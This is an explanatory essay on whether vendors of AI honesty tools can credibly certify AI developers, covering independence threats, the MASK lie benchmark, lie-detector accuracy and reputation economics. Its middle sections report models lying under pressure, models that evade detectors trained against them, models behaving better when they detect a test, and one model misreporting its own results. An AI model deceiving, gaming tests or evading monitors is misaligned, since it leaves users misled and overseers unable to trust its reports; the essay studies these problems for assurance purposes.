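# Can companies that sell AI honesty tools also be credible independent assurers?

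## What these vendors sell and what an assurer promises

AI honesty tools are software and services that test or monitor whether an AI model says what it believes and reports truthfully what it did. Here, what a model "believes" means what its inner workings, or its answers when nothing is at stake, suggest it holds to be true. AI assurance is a reasoned verdict on a claim about a model or its maker, which one party gives so that others can rely on it. Some firms now offer both, sometimes to the same company. Whether outsiders have good reason to believe such a firm depends largely on how it earns money and who can check its work.

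Outside scrutiny of AI companies became a public issue in 2026, after autonomous systems from OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The narrower programme that followed in November consists of embedded assessments, in which outside staff work inside a developer's systems for a set period. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will carry them out, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

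Goodfire is a startup in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and it sells a platform called Silico. Enterprise customers pay $1,000 a month for each user, and research projects staffed by Goodfire's own engineers can cost $1 million or more, according to *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Goodfire's researchers will use Silico to examine models at OpenAI. OpenAI's researchers will use the findings to improve safety, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the help but thought the arrangement looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI."

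In the simplest such case, OpenAI would pay for the platform like any other customer, the platform would flag deceptive behaviour in a model, and Goodfire would then publish a report on that model. Here, OpenAI is the developer and Goodfire is the assurer. The relying party is anyone who acts on the report without seeing the evidence behind it, such as a hospital choosing a model or an insurer pricing a policy.

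The hospital cannot repeat the work, because the evidence is on OpenAI's machines and OpenAI decides who sees it. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides each request for more access. It may ask for redactions of non-public information, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full version. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redaction even of the evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, so a reader can learn that something is missing without learning what it was.

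The hospital could run its own tests on the public version of the model, but it would learn nothing about training records or unreleased versions. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could pass anyway.

Most people rely on the assurer's name instead of examining the evidence. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned focus groups with 35 members of the public. Its *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) reports that participants judged technology by brand familiarity, word of mouth and certification marks.

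### Tools, evaluations, audits, certificates and accreditation

A tool is software that its user runs, and what the user does with the result is the user's business. The honesty tools now on offer fall roughly into five product lines:

- Benchmarks are fixed sets of prompts with a scoring rule; an honesty benchmark may record a model's answer under neutral conditions, give the model a reason to say something else, and count the contradictions.
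- Lie detectors are classifiers that estimate, from a model's internal activity or its replies to follow-up questions, whether the model is asserting something it represents as false.
- Transcript analysis tools, such as Transluce's Docent, help people search the long records that AI agents leave behind and find behaviour they would otherwise miss.
- Interpretability platforms, such as Silico, decompose a model's processing into features that a researcher can inspect, which Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* presents as a way to "understand and debug" it.
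- Live monitors watch agents at work: Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) introduced one called Watcher, which looks for more than twenty kinds of failure, including deception and dangerous code.

An evaluation uses tools like these to measure something about a particular model. OpenAI describes independent evaluations as open-ended testing, in which outside teams use their own methods to reach a claim about a capability. For GPT-5, the subjects included deception and scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing cooperative). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats such work as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards, which can inform a verdict but is not itself a verdict.

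An audit compares the auditor's findings with criteria set beforehand. A certificate is a formal statement that a product, system or organisation meets a published standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organisations manage AI. Accreditation is a recognised body's confirmation that certifiers and testers are themselves competent and impartial. In Britain, that body is UKAS, the national accreditation service.

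Honesty tools and assurance differ most in who receives the promise. A tool vendor promises the buyer that the software works. An assurer promises people who have bought nothing from it that it saw enough evidence, understood it, and had no significant stake in the answer. A disappointed customer can easily hold the vendor to its promise by cancelling, but outsiders who relied on a bad verdict may not find out until something goes wrong.

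The upper layers are little developed for AI. DSIT found no fully active certification schemes for AI assurance in Britain in 2024. A year later, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reported that some certifications of competence in AI assurance existed, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. The government judged the market too immature for accreditation to deliver its full benefits, and chose to begin by building a profession of individual assurers.

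The word "assurance" has no settled meaning. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from business accounting between audits and assurance. It describes an audit as examining outcomes, mostly after a company has deployed its system, to find what is wrong. Assurance also covers the processes that produced those outcomes, continues throughout the system's life, and includes working with the developer to reduce risks. There are good reasons to want that help, but it makes it harder for the assurer to stay independent, because an assurer who helps shape a system will eventually assess its own advice.

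The international standard ISO/IEC 17000 classifies assessments by who does them. A first-party assessment is done by the organisation that provides the product, and a second-party assessment by one with a user's interest in it. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. OpenAI's tests of its own models are first-party, and a bank's tests of a model it means to deploy are second-party. Kim and colleagues define "third-party" more loosely, requiring only that assessors come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would include another department of the same company. Goodfire easily meets this looser definition, but it is much less clear whether a firm that supplies the developer with tools also counts as independent under the ISO wording.

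### Five threats to independence

Accountants have faced this problem for far longer than AI evaluators, and their international code of ethics groups the dangers into five types of threat. A threat is a circumstance that could compromise an assurer's judgement, so the examples below don't show that anyone's judgement has been compromised.

The most familiar threat to independence is self-interest, when the assurer stands to gain or lose by what it concludes. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire while trying to understand why their models had caused security breaches, and The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying the firm. Goodfire reportedly declined, which Mowshowitz counts in its favour. Still, having discussed a purchase at that price, OpenAI might make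 another offer. Goodfire is also backed by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, so not all of its interests favour OpenAI.

A vendor's commercial interests need not favour lenient findings. In July 2026 Apollo published lessons from attacking "auto mode", Anthropic's system for deciding whether a coding agent's next action should go ahead. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* lists the exercise beside Apollo's own monitor. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a version of Watcher that blocks dangerous actions by coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code. Apollo was testing a product that does much the same job as one it sells, so it might gain from a harsh result.

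Self-interest can also change a company gradually. *The case for AGI safety products*, written by an Apollo researcher in a personal capacity, warns that safety companies can get "pulled sideways" by profit. A firm might start by selling safety evaluations to AI developers, find that the same developers will pay more for capability tests and training environments, and shift toward that work. The post still defends building such companies, arguing that in some fields, especially monitoring, what customers pay for is close enough to what reduces serious risk. The researcher admits to a personal worry about motivated reasoning, since almost any trade of safety for profit can be defended as helping safety in the long run.

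Self-review arises when assurers assess something they designed, supplied or advised on. Goodfire's work at OpenAI shows how easily this can happen without bad faith. Goodfire gives its findings to OpenAI's researchers, who change a model's training in response. If Goodfire later reports on whether that model is honest, it is partly assessing the results of its own advice. A vendor of live monitors would have a more serious version of this problem if a customer asked it to certify that the monitor had missed no deception, because any missed lie it found would be evidence of a fault in its own product.

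The code uses "advocacy" for an assurer that promotes a client's position until its objectivity suffers. When Apollo launched Watcher, it announced a partnership with Tailscale, whose product Aperture gathers the logs that Watcher reads, and promoted the two products together. Apollo would now be poorly placed to give outsiders a verdict on Aperture. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), co-written by Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, proposes claims that a developer's monitoring ought to satisfy, including that monitors cover every internal use of its agents and would catch an agent that went rogue. The proposal may be sound safety policy, but it would also enlarge the market for Apollo, which sells monitors and carries out embedded evaluations. In accountants' terms, this is closer to self-interest than to advocacy, because Hobbhahn is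 arguing for his own company's position rather than a client's.

Familiarity is the risk that a long or close relationship will leave an assurer too sympathetic to the people it assesses or too ready to accept their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months, after earlier joint research on training models not to scheme and on how models behave when they suspect they are being tested. This risk seems hard to avoid entirely, because the people who know a developer's systems well enough to find a hidden problem have often learned them by working alongside that developer's staff. OpenAI's protocols for the programme do cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

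Accountants use "intimidation" to mean any pressure, real or perceived, that deters an assurer from acting objectively. When METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that OpenAI softened a finding, but an evaluator who writes with the client's lawyers in mind may soften one without being asked, and readers would be unable to detect it.

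Clients can restrict assessors' conversations as well as their publications. NPR reports that Apollo's terms require the assessors to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and is not on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale told NPR that interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

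Taking no money does not remove this threat. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its six-week pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce also hopes for broader access in a second assessment in early 2027, and the two sides have not settled the details. Its main protection is that it will publicly report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

### The market for AI assurance

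In the latest official count, from November 2024, DSIT estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance goods and services in the UK, with about 12,572 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added (what a business contributes to the economy). In September 2025, the UK government repeated the number of firms and the £1.01 billion but raised its projection for 2035 from £6.53 billion to more than £18.8 billion. The count covers every kind of AI assurance, including checks for bias and accuracy, and does not list honesty tools separately.

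Only 84 of the 524 suppliers (16%) were specialised assurance companies, up from 17 in a 2023 study, though they contributed £0.36 billion of the value. Another 225 (43%) were AI developers, 182 were diversified firms with other lines of business, and 33 were companies that had adopted AI and did the assurance work in-house. The government describes third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market.

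These vendors mostly sell help. DSIT sorts their products into two main groups: consulting, advice, training and procedures in one, and technical tools for assessing AI systems in the other. A company can buy either for its own use without any outsider receiving a verdict. Outsiders also cannot easily tell good suppliers from bad ones. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, the study behind the 2024 figures, lists information asymmetries among the main barriers to growth, and the trade association techUK notes that the sector has no professional body to set and uphold standards.

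The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together four UK regulators, asked assurers how they work. The providers in DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024) shared no single definition of AI assurance, and many said customers came to them mainly because of their reputation. Some seconded staff into clients' teams because it was otherwise difficult to see the clients' systems. When providers found weaknesses in an assessment, many offered "mitigation solutions", but the client remained responsible for implementing them. How involved a provider became depended on the level of risk, and larger providers generally took an active part. If the same firm later reassesses the system, it will be checking fixes that it recommended and may have been paid to design.

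## What honesty tests can show, and how selling them changes that

Assurers need to test whether a model is honest, but people often test whether it is accurate instead. A model is accurate when its beliefs are true and honest when its statements match its beliefs, so a model that believes the wrong date for a battle and reports that date is mistaken but not lying. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, complain that developers often present accuracy scores as evidence of honesty. One test they have in mind is TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Large models now do well on it, but that may only mean they know more, and their scores are a poor guide to what they will say when a lie would be useful.

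### How MASK measures lying

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built MASK to measure honesty separately. Each item concerns a proposition with a checkable answer, such as whether living woolly mammoths can be found in the San Diego Zoo. The method has three steps:

1. Elicit the belief. The tester asks the model the question neutrally, three times, and for yes-or-no propositions adds two related questions. If the answers conflict, the tester records that the model has no belief, and nothing it says on that item counts as a lie.
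2. Apply pressure. A prompt written by a person puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some purpose, such as a press statement for a client with something to hide.
3. Compare. A second language model reads the responses and extracts the position each one takes on the proposition. A program then checks whether the statement under pressure contradicts the belief. If it does, the model lied.

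About a quarter of the items on Scale AI's private version have no neutral questions. In these items, the instructions give the model the facts in confidence and encourage it to tell the user something else, so there is no doubt about what information it has.

Ren and colleagues checked the automated scoring by hand on 150 examples and agreed with it 86.4% of the time. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, they also asked it whether its answer was true, and its replies matched the MASK labels in 83.6% of cases. These levels of agreement are good enough to compare models that differ widely, but an assurer should hesitate to rank two models a few points apart.

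The early results justified measuring honesty separately from accuracy. Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, and no model they charted was plainly honest on more than 46% of items. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A buyer who judged honesty by accuracy would often have picked the less honest model.

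MASK covers only outright falsehoods. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard defines honesty as the share of items on which the model did not lie, so a model that evaded every question would score 100%. Evasive answers and missing beliefs make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses, and both count as honest.

### Current scores

The leaderboard uses 500 private items, and its scores run from about 42 to 96 out of 100. For newer models, most published figures come from the developers. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on an Anthropic document from April 2026, gives the company's results for three Claude models. xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 reports a variant called MASK-Rectified. The table converts all the scores to lie rates, so lower is better.

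| Model | Lie rate | Test items | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | All 1,500 | Ren and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | All 1,500 | Ren and colleagues |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.3% | 500 private | Scale Labs |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Thinking) | 4.7% | 500 private | Scale Labs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.9% | Public | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | Public | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.6% | Public | Anthropic |
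| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified | xAI |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified | xAI |

The table does not support a ranking with Grok at the top, because xAI changed the grading so that a response does not count as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. There is a case for this change, since actors are not lying when they speak their lines. But Ren and colleagues had tried to leave obvious role-play out of the dataset. The two teams therefore seem to disagree about which items are role-play, and the score depends on which team is right. xAI also corrected its MASK result five days after publishing the card.

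Anthropic's newer results show that how honest a model appears depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 did worse on MASK than other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. It was more likely to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when a system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) steered it that way. In its reasoning, it identified the claims as false and "low-harm". Some of those answers might not have counted as dishonest under xAI's grading. The same document also reports an automated audit of about 4,100 simulated investigations, in which Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more honest than earlier models and less likely to claim it had finished a task when it hadn't. The audit would matter more to a hospital that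 wants an agent to report its work truthfully, while MASK would matter more to a newspaper worried about disinformation.

A developer that runs its own test also decides what a bad result means. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, xAI set itself a limit of 50% dishonesty on MASK. A week after publishing that limit, it announced Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant, which may be true, but it did not need anyone outside the company to agree.

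### Lie detectors

With MASK, the tester chooses the question and can ask it again neutrally. A monitor of a working agent usually has only the conversation, and perhaps the model's internal activity, from which to estimate whether the model is lying. To measure how well a detector does this, researchers need models they know are lying.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that make statements they believe to be false. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* reports that the researchers used five testbeds to compare ways of making such models honest and of detecting their lies. Simple methods worked best. Further training on general examples of honesty raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%.

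The best detection method was to ask the model separately whether what it had said was false. This achieved an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. The researchers took the result as a sign that coherent, strategic deception does not arise easily, since even models trained to lie revealed their lies under separate questioning. That is encouraging about today's models, but an assurer can't rely on it too heavily, because a model that did deceive strategically would presumably lie when questioned too.

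Detectors also perform worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. In 2026, Anthropic researchers trained detectors on lies from open-source models in 12 settings. Training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie, but it reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, according to ZenML's *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors for AI Safety* (2026). Larger models that the researchers had only prompted to look for lies often did better. A vendor could truthfully advertise an AUROC of 0.95 for a detector that could easily score only 0.70 when a customer uses it.

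Some of the models used to test honesty tools may not be lying. A model that has learned to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that many models trained to lie don't meet this condition, which makes earlier results, both good and bad, hard to interpret. They built 13 new models trained to lie and checked each one's written reasoning for the hidden belief.

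The largest public comparison so far was Aletheia's Quest, a month-long contest that Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric ran in July 2026. EleutherAI, a research group that competed, has described the design and its own results. Nineteen teams submitted detectors for models from three families, including versions the organisers had trained to lie in different styles. Detectors on the black-box track could read the conversation, send questions to the model being tested and use a smaller, trusted model. The white-box track added access to the tested model's internal activity.

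EleutherAI reached an AUROC of 0.926 on the black-box track and 0.945 on the white-box track, but a team from Groningen overtook it on the last day with roughly 0.95 and 0.97. These scores come from two validation sets. When EleutherAI wrote, the organisers had not yet announced the final ranking on unreleased data. One validation set was nearly trivial, because a baseline that asks a language model for its opinion scored 0.96 on it. The same baseline did little better than chance on the other set.

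EleutherAI acknowledges that its method may not be lie detection in the full sense. The trusted model answers the question itself, breaks the suspect's reply into separate claims, and looks for any that are false or misleading. In a side experiment, the suspect gave the same reply to 120 trivia questions, saying it was sorry but did not know, although it could reliably answer half of them. Judge models still picked out the false denials better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.76, apparently by using their own knowledge to estimate which questions the suspect could answer. This works as long as the judge and suspect have similar knowledge. It should work less well when the suspect is more capable than the judge, as a developer's newest model often would be.

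Looking inside the model was of limited help. Each of the five simple internal probes that EleutherAI examined gave significantly reversed ratings on at least one unfamiliar dataset, scoring honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

The contest left out much of what a buyer of agent monitoring would worry about. Most of the lies were factual claims that a judge could check. An agent on a long task can mislead by leaving things out or slanting its report without stating a clear falsehood, which EleutherAI considers harder to label and to detect. Anthropic says its own detectors have a similar limitation, because they score assertions and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

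### What a flag is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. An assurer collects 1,000 transcripts of a model at work, and 20 of them contain a lie. Its detector flags 80% of the dishonest transcripts and 5% of the honest ones.

- Of the 20 dishonest transcripts, it flags 16 and misses 4.
- Of the 980 honest transcripts, it flags 49.
- It therefore raises 65 flags, of which 16 are right, or about one in four.

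This hypothetical detector is about as good as those in the contest. The average of its accuracy on dishonest transcripts and its accuracy on honest ones is 87.5%, and EleutherAI's detectors scored 83.2% and 89.0% on the same measure. Most of its flags are wrong because lies are rare. If 2 in 1,000 transcripts were dishonest, about one flag in 32 would be right.

If people reviewed every flag and judged them all correctly, an assurer could certify that a detector with stated error rates flagged 65 of 1,000 transcripts from a named version of the model, and that reviewers confirmed 16 lies. The assurer could not certify on this evidence that the model is honest, or even that it lied 65 times. A model that never lied would still draw about 50 flags, so the case for dishonesty from the flag count rests on the other 15. If the detector's real false-alarm rate were 6.5% instead of 5%, an honest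 model would draw 65. The assurer could also estimate how many lies the detector missed, but that estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. If the detector caught only 40% of this model's lies instead of the assumed 80%, reviewers would confirm 8, and the assurer would conclude that there were 10 in all when there were 20.

The certificate is only as reliable as the detector's measured error rates. Those rates come from tests on known lies, which may differ from the lies of the model being assessed. The firm that sells the detector usually knows the most about its error rates, but it has a commercial reason to quote the favorable ones.

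### Selling the detector and certifying with it

A developer that buys a lie detector will naturally want to use it to improve its models, most obviously by running it during training and penalising the answers it flags. The model can then avoid the penalty by lying less, or by lying in ways that the detector misses. Either way the detector flags fewer answers, so the developer can't tell from its score alone which has happened. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, a 2025 paper from the research group FAR.AI, reports that training with a lie detector can produce either outcome.

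This problem is specific to the trade in honesty tools. A lie detector can lose its value as evidence because a developer used it as intended, whereas a bathroom scale stays just as accurate when its owner diets. If a vendor sells its detector to a developer and later uses it to certify the developer's model, the vendor may be certifying only that the model has learned to pass.

Training against a detector is the most direct way to produce a model that evades it, but a developer can also select for evasion without penalising any flagged answers. For example, it might run the detector on ten candidate versions of a model and release the one with the fewest flags, which selects partly for whatever the detector misses.

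Developers already train for honesty and then publish honesty scores. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the company trained the model to be honest and tested it with MASK. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a language model that judges the severity of undesirable behaviour so that xAI can reduce the reward accordingly. The company then measures lying with a modified MASK. This practice is acceptable, and a developer that did not train for honesty would deserve more criticism. But an outsider can't tell from the score alone how closely the training resembled the test.

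A vendor therefore has to base its verdict on a different test from the tool it sells, or on a held-out test, which the developer never gets to train on. The easiest way to do this is to hold back some of the questions, as Scale AI does with its 500 private MASK items. Ren and colleagues published the other 1,000 along with their code, so outsiders can check the method, but developers can also train on those items. If a model did much better on the public items than on the private ones, that would suggest it had memorised answers. However, the same kinds of annotators wrote both sets by the same procedure, so a model that had learned to handle MASK's style of pressure could do well on both and still lie elsewhere.

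Using a different method for assurance than the product uses gives better protection. If the product checks transcripts for signs of lying, the assurer could reach its verdict by comparing an agent's reports with independent logs of its actions. A model that had learned to sound truthful to the detector would gain little in that comparison.

Even a secret test becomes less reliable if the developer can keep trying it. In Aletheia's Quest, teams could submit a new detector every 30 minutes. EleutherAI's balanced accuracy (the average described above) rose from 0.71 in the first week to 0.87 by the end of the second, after 26 submissions. It had designed most of them to learn something from the result. That was legitimate in a contest, and the organisers kept separate data for the final ranking. But a developer with the same freedom could tune its model to a certifier's hidden test without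 seeing the questions. An assurer should therefore limit the number of attempts and publish how many the developer used.

Reserving its best detector for verdicts costs the vendor money, because that detector may be the one customers most want to buy and would then earn only assessment fees. A separate test also doesn't remove the threat of self-review. If a developer trains a model with the vendor's product for a year and the model then fails the vendor's held-out test, the product may have taught the model to evade detection.

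Rules can deal with that threat by keeping the sales team away from the verdict, or by barring the firm from giving one, but they can't make the evidence easier to interpret. A wholly independent assurer that ran the same detector on the same model under licence would face the same difficulty, even with no product to defend. It would need the developer's training records to find out whether the detector's output had influenced training or the choice of version.

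### Models that recognise tests, and verdicts that expire

A held-out test can still fail if the model notices it is being tested. During its own behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts, signs that the model was treating the situation as a test were linked to a concrete choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the LessWrong post that reports these figures, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers do not know how much to discount a good result.

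A small experiment suggests that the discount could be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment that tempts models to cheat. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experimenter calls the work very tentative, and it measured cheating in only one environment, not lying in general.

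The same post describes a more awkward problem: a model's explanation can mislead people who review flags by hand. Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely on most of the benchmark that when the automatic grader flagged some runs, peralice read the model's account and suspected that the grader had bugs. Closer inspection showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. The reviewers in the invented example above confirm all 16 real lies, but real reviewers may dismiss some of those flags because the model explains itself well.

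A test result applies to one version of a model, and versions are soon replaced. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later on September 1, and Fable 5.2 about ten weeks after that on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Apollo's embedded pilot at OpenAI lasted four months, so an assessment of that length could begin with one Fable model and end after its replacement was on sale.

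An assurer also cannot assume that a newer version is at least as honest as the last. Mythos 5.1 did worse on MASK than its recent predecessors, and the lie rate xAI reported nearly tripled from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, though from a very low base. A certificate would have to name the version it covers and expire when the developer replaced that version.

It would also have to name the configuration. Anthropic ran its MASK test on Mythos 5.1, which it offers only to vetted users. The public gets Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model but passes some blocked requests to other Claude models. Anthropic found that these handovers made behaviour slightly worse on several of its measures. A hospital using Fable 5.1 would sometimes get answers from a model that the MASK result did not cover.

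## When honesty pays for an assurer that also sells products

An assurer with good evidence must also be willing to report it. Some people would publish a damaging verdict whatever the consequences. Relying parties can't see an assurer's motives, but they can ask whether it would make more money by telling the truth or by hiding it.

### The honesty condition

Suppose an assurer has found that a developer's model deceives its users, and is considering a clean report anyway. As an illustration, the false report is unprofitable when

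p × L > q × (M + S)

- p is the chance that outsiders discover the report was false.
- L is the loss to the firm if they do.
- q is the chance that a bad verdict would lose the client.
- M is the present value (what future profit is worth today) of assessing this client.
- S is the present value of selling products to the same client.

The left side is the average cost of lying and the right side is the average cost of honesty. If M is $1 million, S is $4 million, q is 0.5 and p is 5%, honesty costs the firm $2.5 million on average. A lie has only a one in 20 chance of coming out, so exposure would have to cost more than $50 million for lying to cost more than honesty on average. If the firm sold this client no products, honesty would cost $0.5 million on average, and the threshold would be $10 million.

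The condition leaves out fines, lawsuits and any new business that a reputation for toughness might bring. It also describes a deliberate lie, although an assurer could more comfortably convince itself that an ambiguous result was fine. The same calculation shows which conclusion its interests would favor in that case.

The condition also means that, with these values of p and q, the client's business must be worth less than 10% of what the firm would lose if it were exposed. If all clients were the same size and all would leave after a scandal, the firm would need more than ten clients.

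In that special case, product sales make no difference. If every client buys $4 million of products as well as $1 million of assurance, both the temptation to be dishonest and the loss from exposure are five times larger. Cross-selling weakens the incentive to be honest when one client buys far more than the others, or when customers would keep the product after a scandal. The second possibility is realistic because a developer might keep using a good debugging tool even after its maker's verdicts had lost all credibility. Exposure would then cost the firm only its assurance profit, and it would need more than 50 equal clients for honesty to pay.

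### Who buys the product

Product sales to companies the firm does not assess have the opposite effect. They give the firm more to lose without increasing its incentive to falsify any one verdict. The table compares three versions of a firm that assesses four developers and earns $1 million from each, with p and q as before.

| Who buys the product | Product profit | Loss needed for honesty | Most the firm could lose |
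|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | $10m | $4m |
| The four developers | $16m | $50m | $20m |
| Hospitals and banks it does not assess | $16m | $10m | $20m |

Who buys a firm's products matters more than whether it sells any. Only the firm that sells to hospitals and banks has enough to lose to meet the condition, and it would still meet it if a scandal drove away half of its product business. The firm with no products fails because it is too small, so banning product sales would not by itself have made it trustworthy.

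This works only if the outside customers care about the verdicts. A hospital that bought a monitor to catch deception would have good reason to drop a vendor caught hiding deception, but a company that bought the same vendor's software to speed up debugging might not.

The two groups of customers may also be harder to separate than they appear in the table. A monitor for coding agents needs access to the agents' logs, so the company that makes the agents could threaten the vendor's whole product business by restricting that access. The vendor's sales may also depend on how well the assessed model sells. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) found that for-profit platforms that publish sellers' reputations and earn a commission on sales have an incentive to inflate the ratings. A monitor vendor has a similar reason to want agents to sell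 well, though a bad verdict might frighten an agent's users into buying monitors.

### Why an honest assurer needs profits to lose

The idea behind L comes from a general theory of reputation. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm would keep a promise about quality if no court could enforce it. They assumed that managers care only about wealth, that customers can't judge quality before they buy, and that as soon as a firm cheats one customer, all the others find out and leave.

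The threat of losing customers does not keep a firm honest if competition has pushed the price of a good product down to its cost, because the firm then earns nothing extra from future sales. It therefore cheats, and customers, expecting this, refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality. A firm keeps its promises only if doing so earns a continuing profit worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. An AI assurer that wins work by charging as little as possible may therefore have the least reason to protect its reputation.

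Klein and Leffler also assumed that a disgraced firm can't return to the industry under a new name. That is a strong assumption for AI assurance, where a firm's main asset is a small group of researchers who could start another firm.

In 1981, the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo applied similar reasoning to auditors. According to Simunic and Stein's *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (1986), she argued that an auditor's income from its other clients acts as a "collateral bond" against cheating for any one of them. She also argued that auditors underbid to win a new client and recover the money in later years, once they know its books and can work more cheaply. If the client leaves early, the auditor loses that future profit, which gives the client power over the auditor. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much as they get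 to know a client. That assumption seems more plausible for an embedded AI assessor, who may spend months learning one developer's internal systems.

The bond works even if the other clients act only in their own interest. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, points out that companies with sound accounts pay for an audit to prove it, and a scandal makes their auditor's signature worth less. They can leave, though they would then have to teach a new auditor their business, or they can stay and demand a lower fee. Either way, the auditor loses income from clients whose audits were honest.

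### How a certifier resists a bribe

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models a certifier's temptation to sell false certificates. In each period, a new seller arrives with one product, whose quality lies between 0 and 1 and equals what informed buyers would pay for it. Only the seller knows the quality in advance. The certifier can test the product for a fee, or offer to certify it at the top grade in return for a bribe. Buyers learn the true quality after using the product, and they never again trust a certifier that has lied.

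Write f for the fee, c for the cost of a test, δ for today's value of a dollar earned next period, and λ for the share of a bribe's value that actually reaches the certifier. Strausz's condition for honesty can then be written as

δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − 2f)(f − c) ≥ λ(1 − f)

The left side is the value of all future honest business. In each period, the seller has a 1 − 2f chance of being good enough to want a test, and each test earns f − c. The 1 − f on the right is the most that a seller with a poor product would pay for a false top grade.

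Strausz found that honesty may require a fee higher than the one a monopolist would choose, because a higher fee reduces the largest bribe that sellers will offer. The effect is small. If tests cost nothing and bribes lose none of their value, the certifier stays honest at the monopolist's fee when δ is at least 0.857, and the best possible fee lowers that threshold only to 0.854. If bribes lose half their value, so that λ is 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.75.

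A company can bribe its assurer by buying the assurer's products. Strausz notes the allegation that the energy company Enron gave its auditor, Arthur Andersen, lucrative additional work in exchange for favourable audits. An AI developer could likewise reward a lenient assurer by ordering more of its software than the developer needs, and outsiders would see an ordinary sale.

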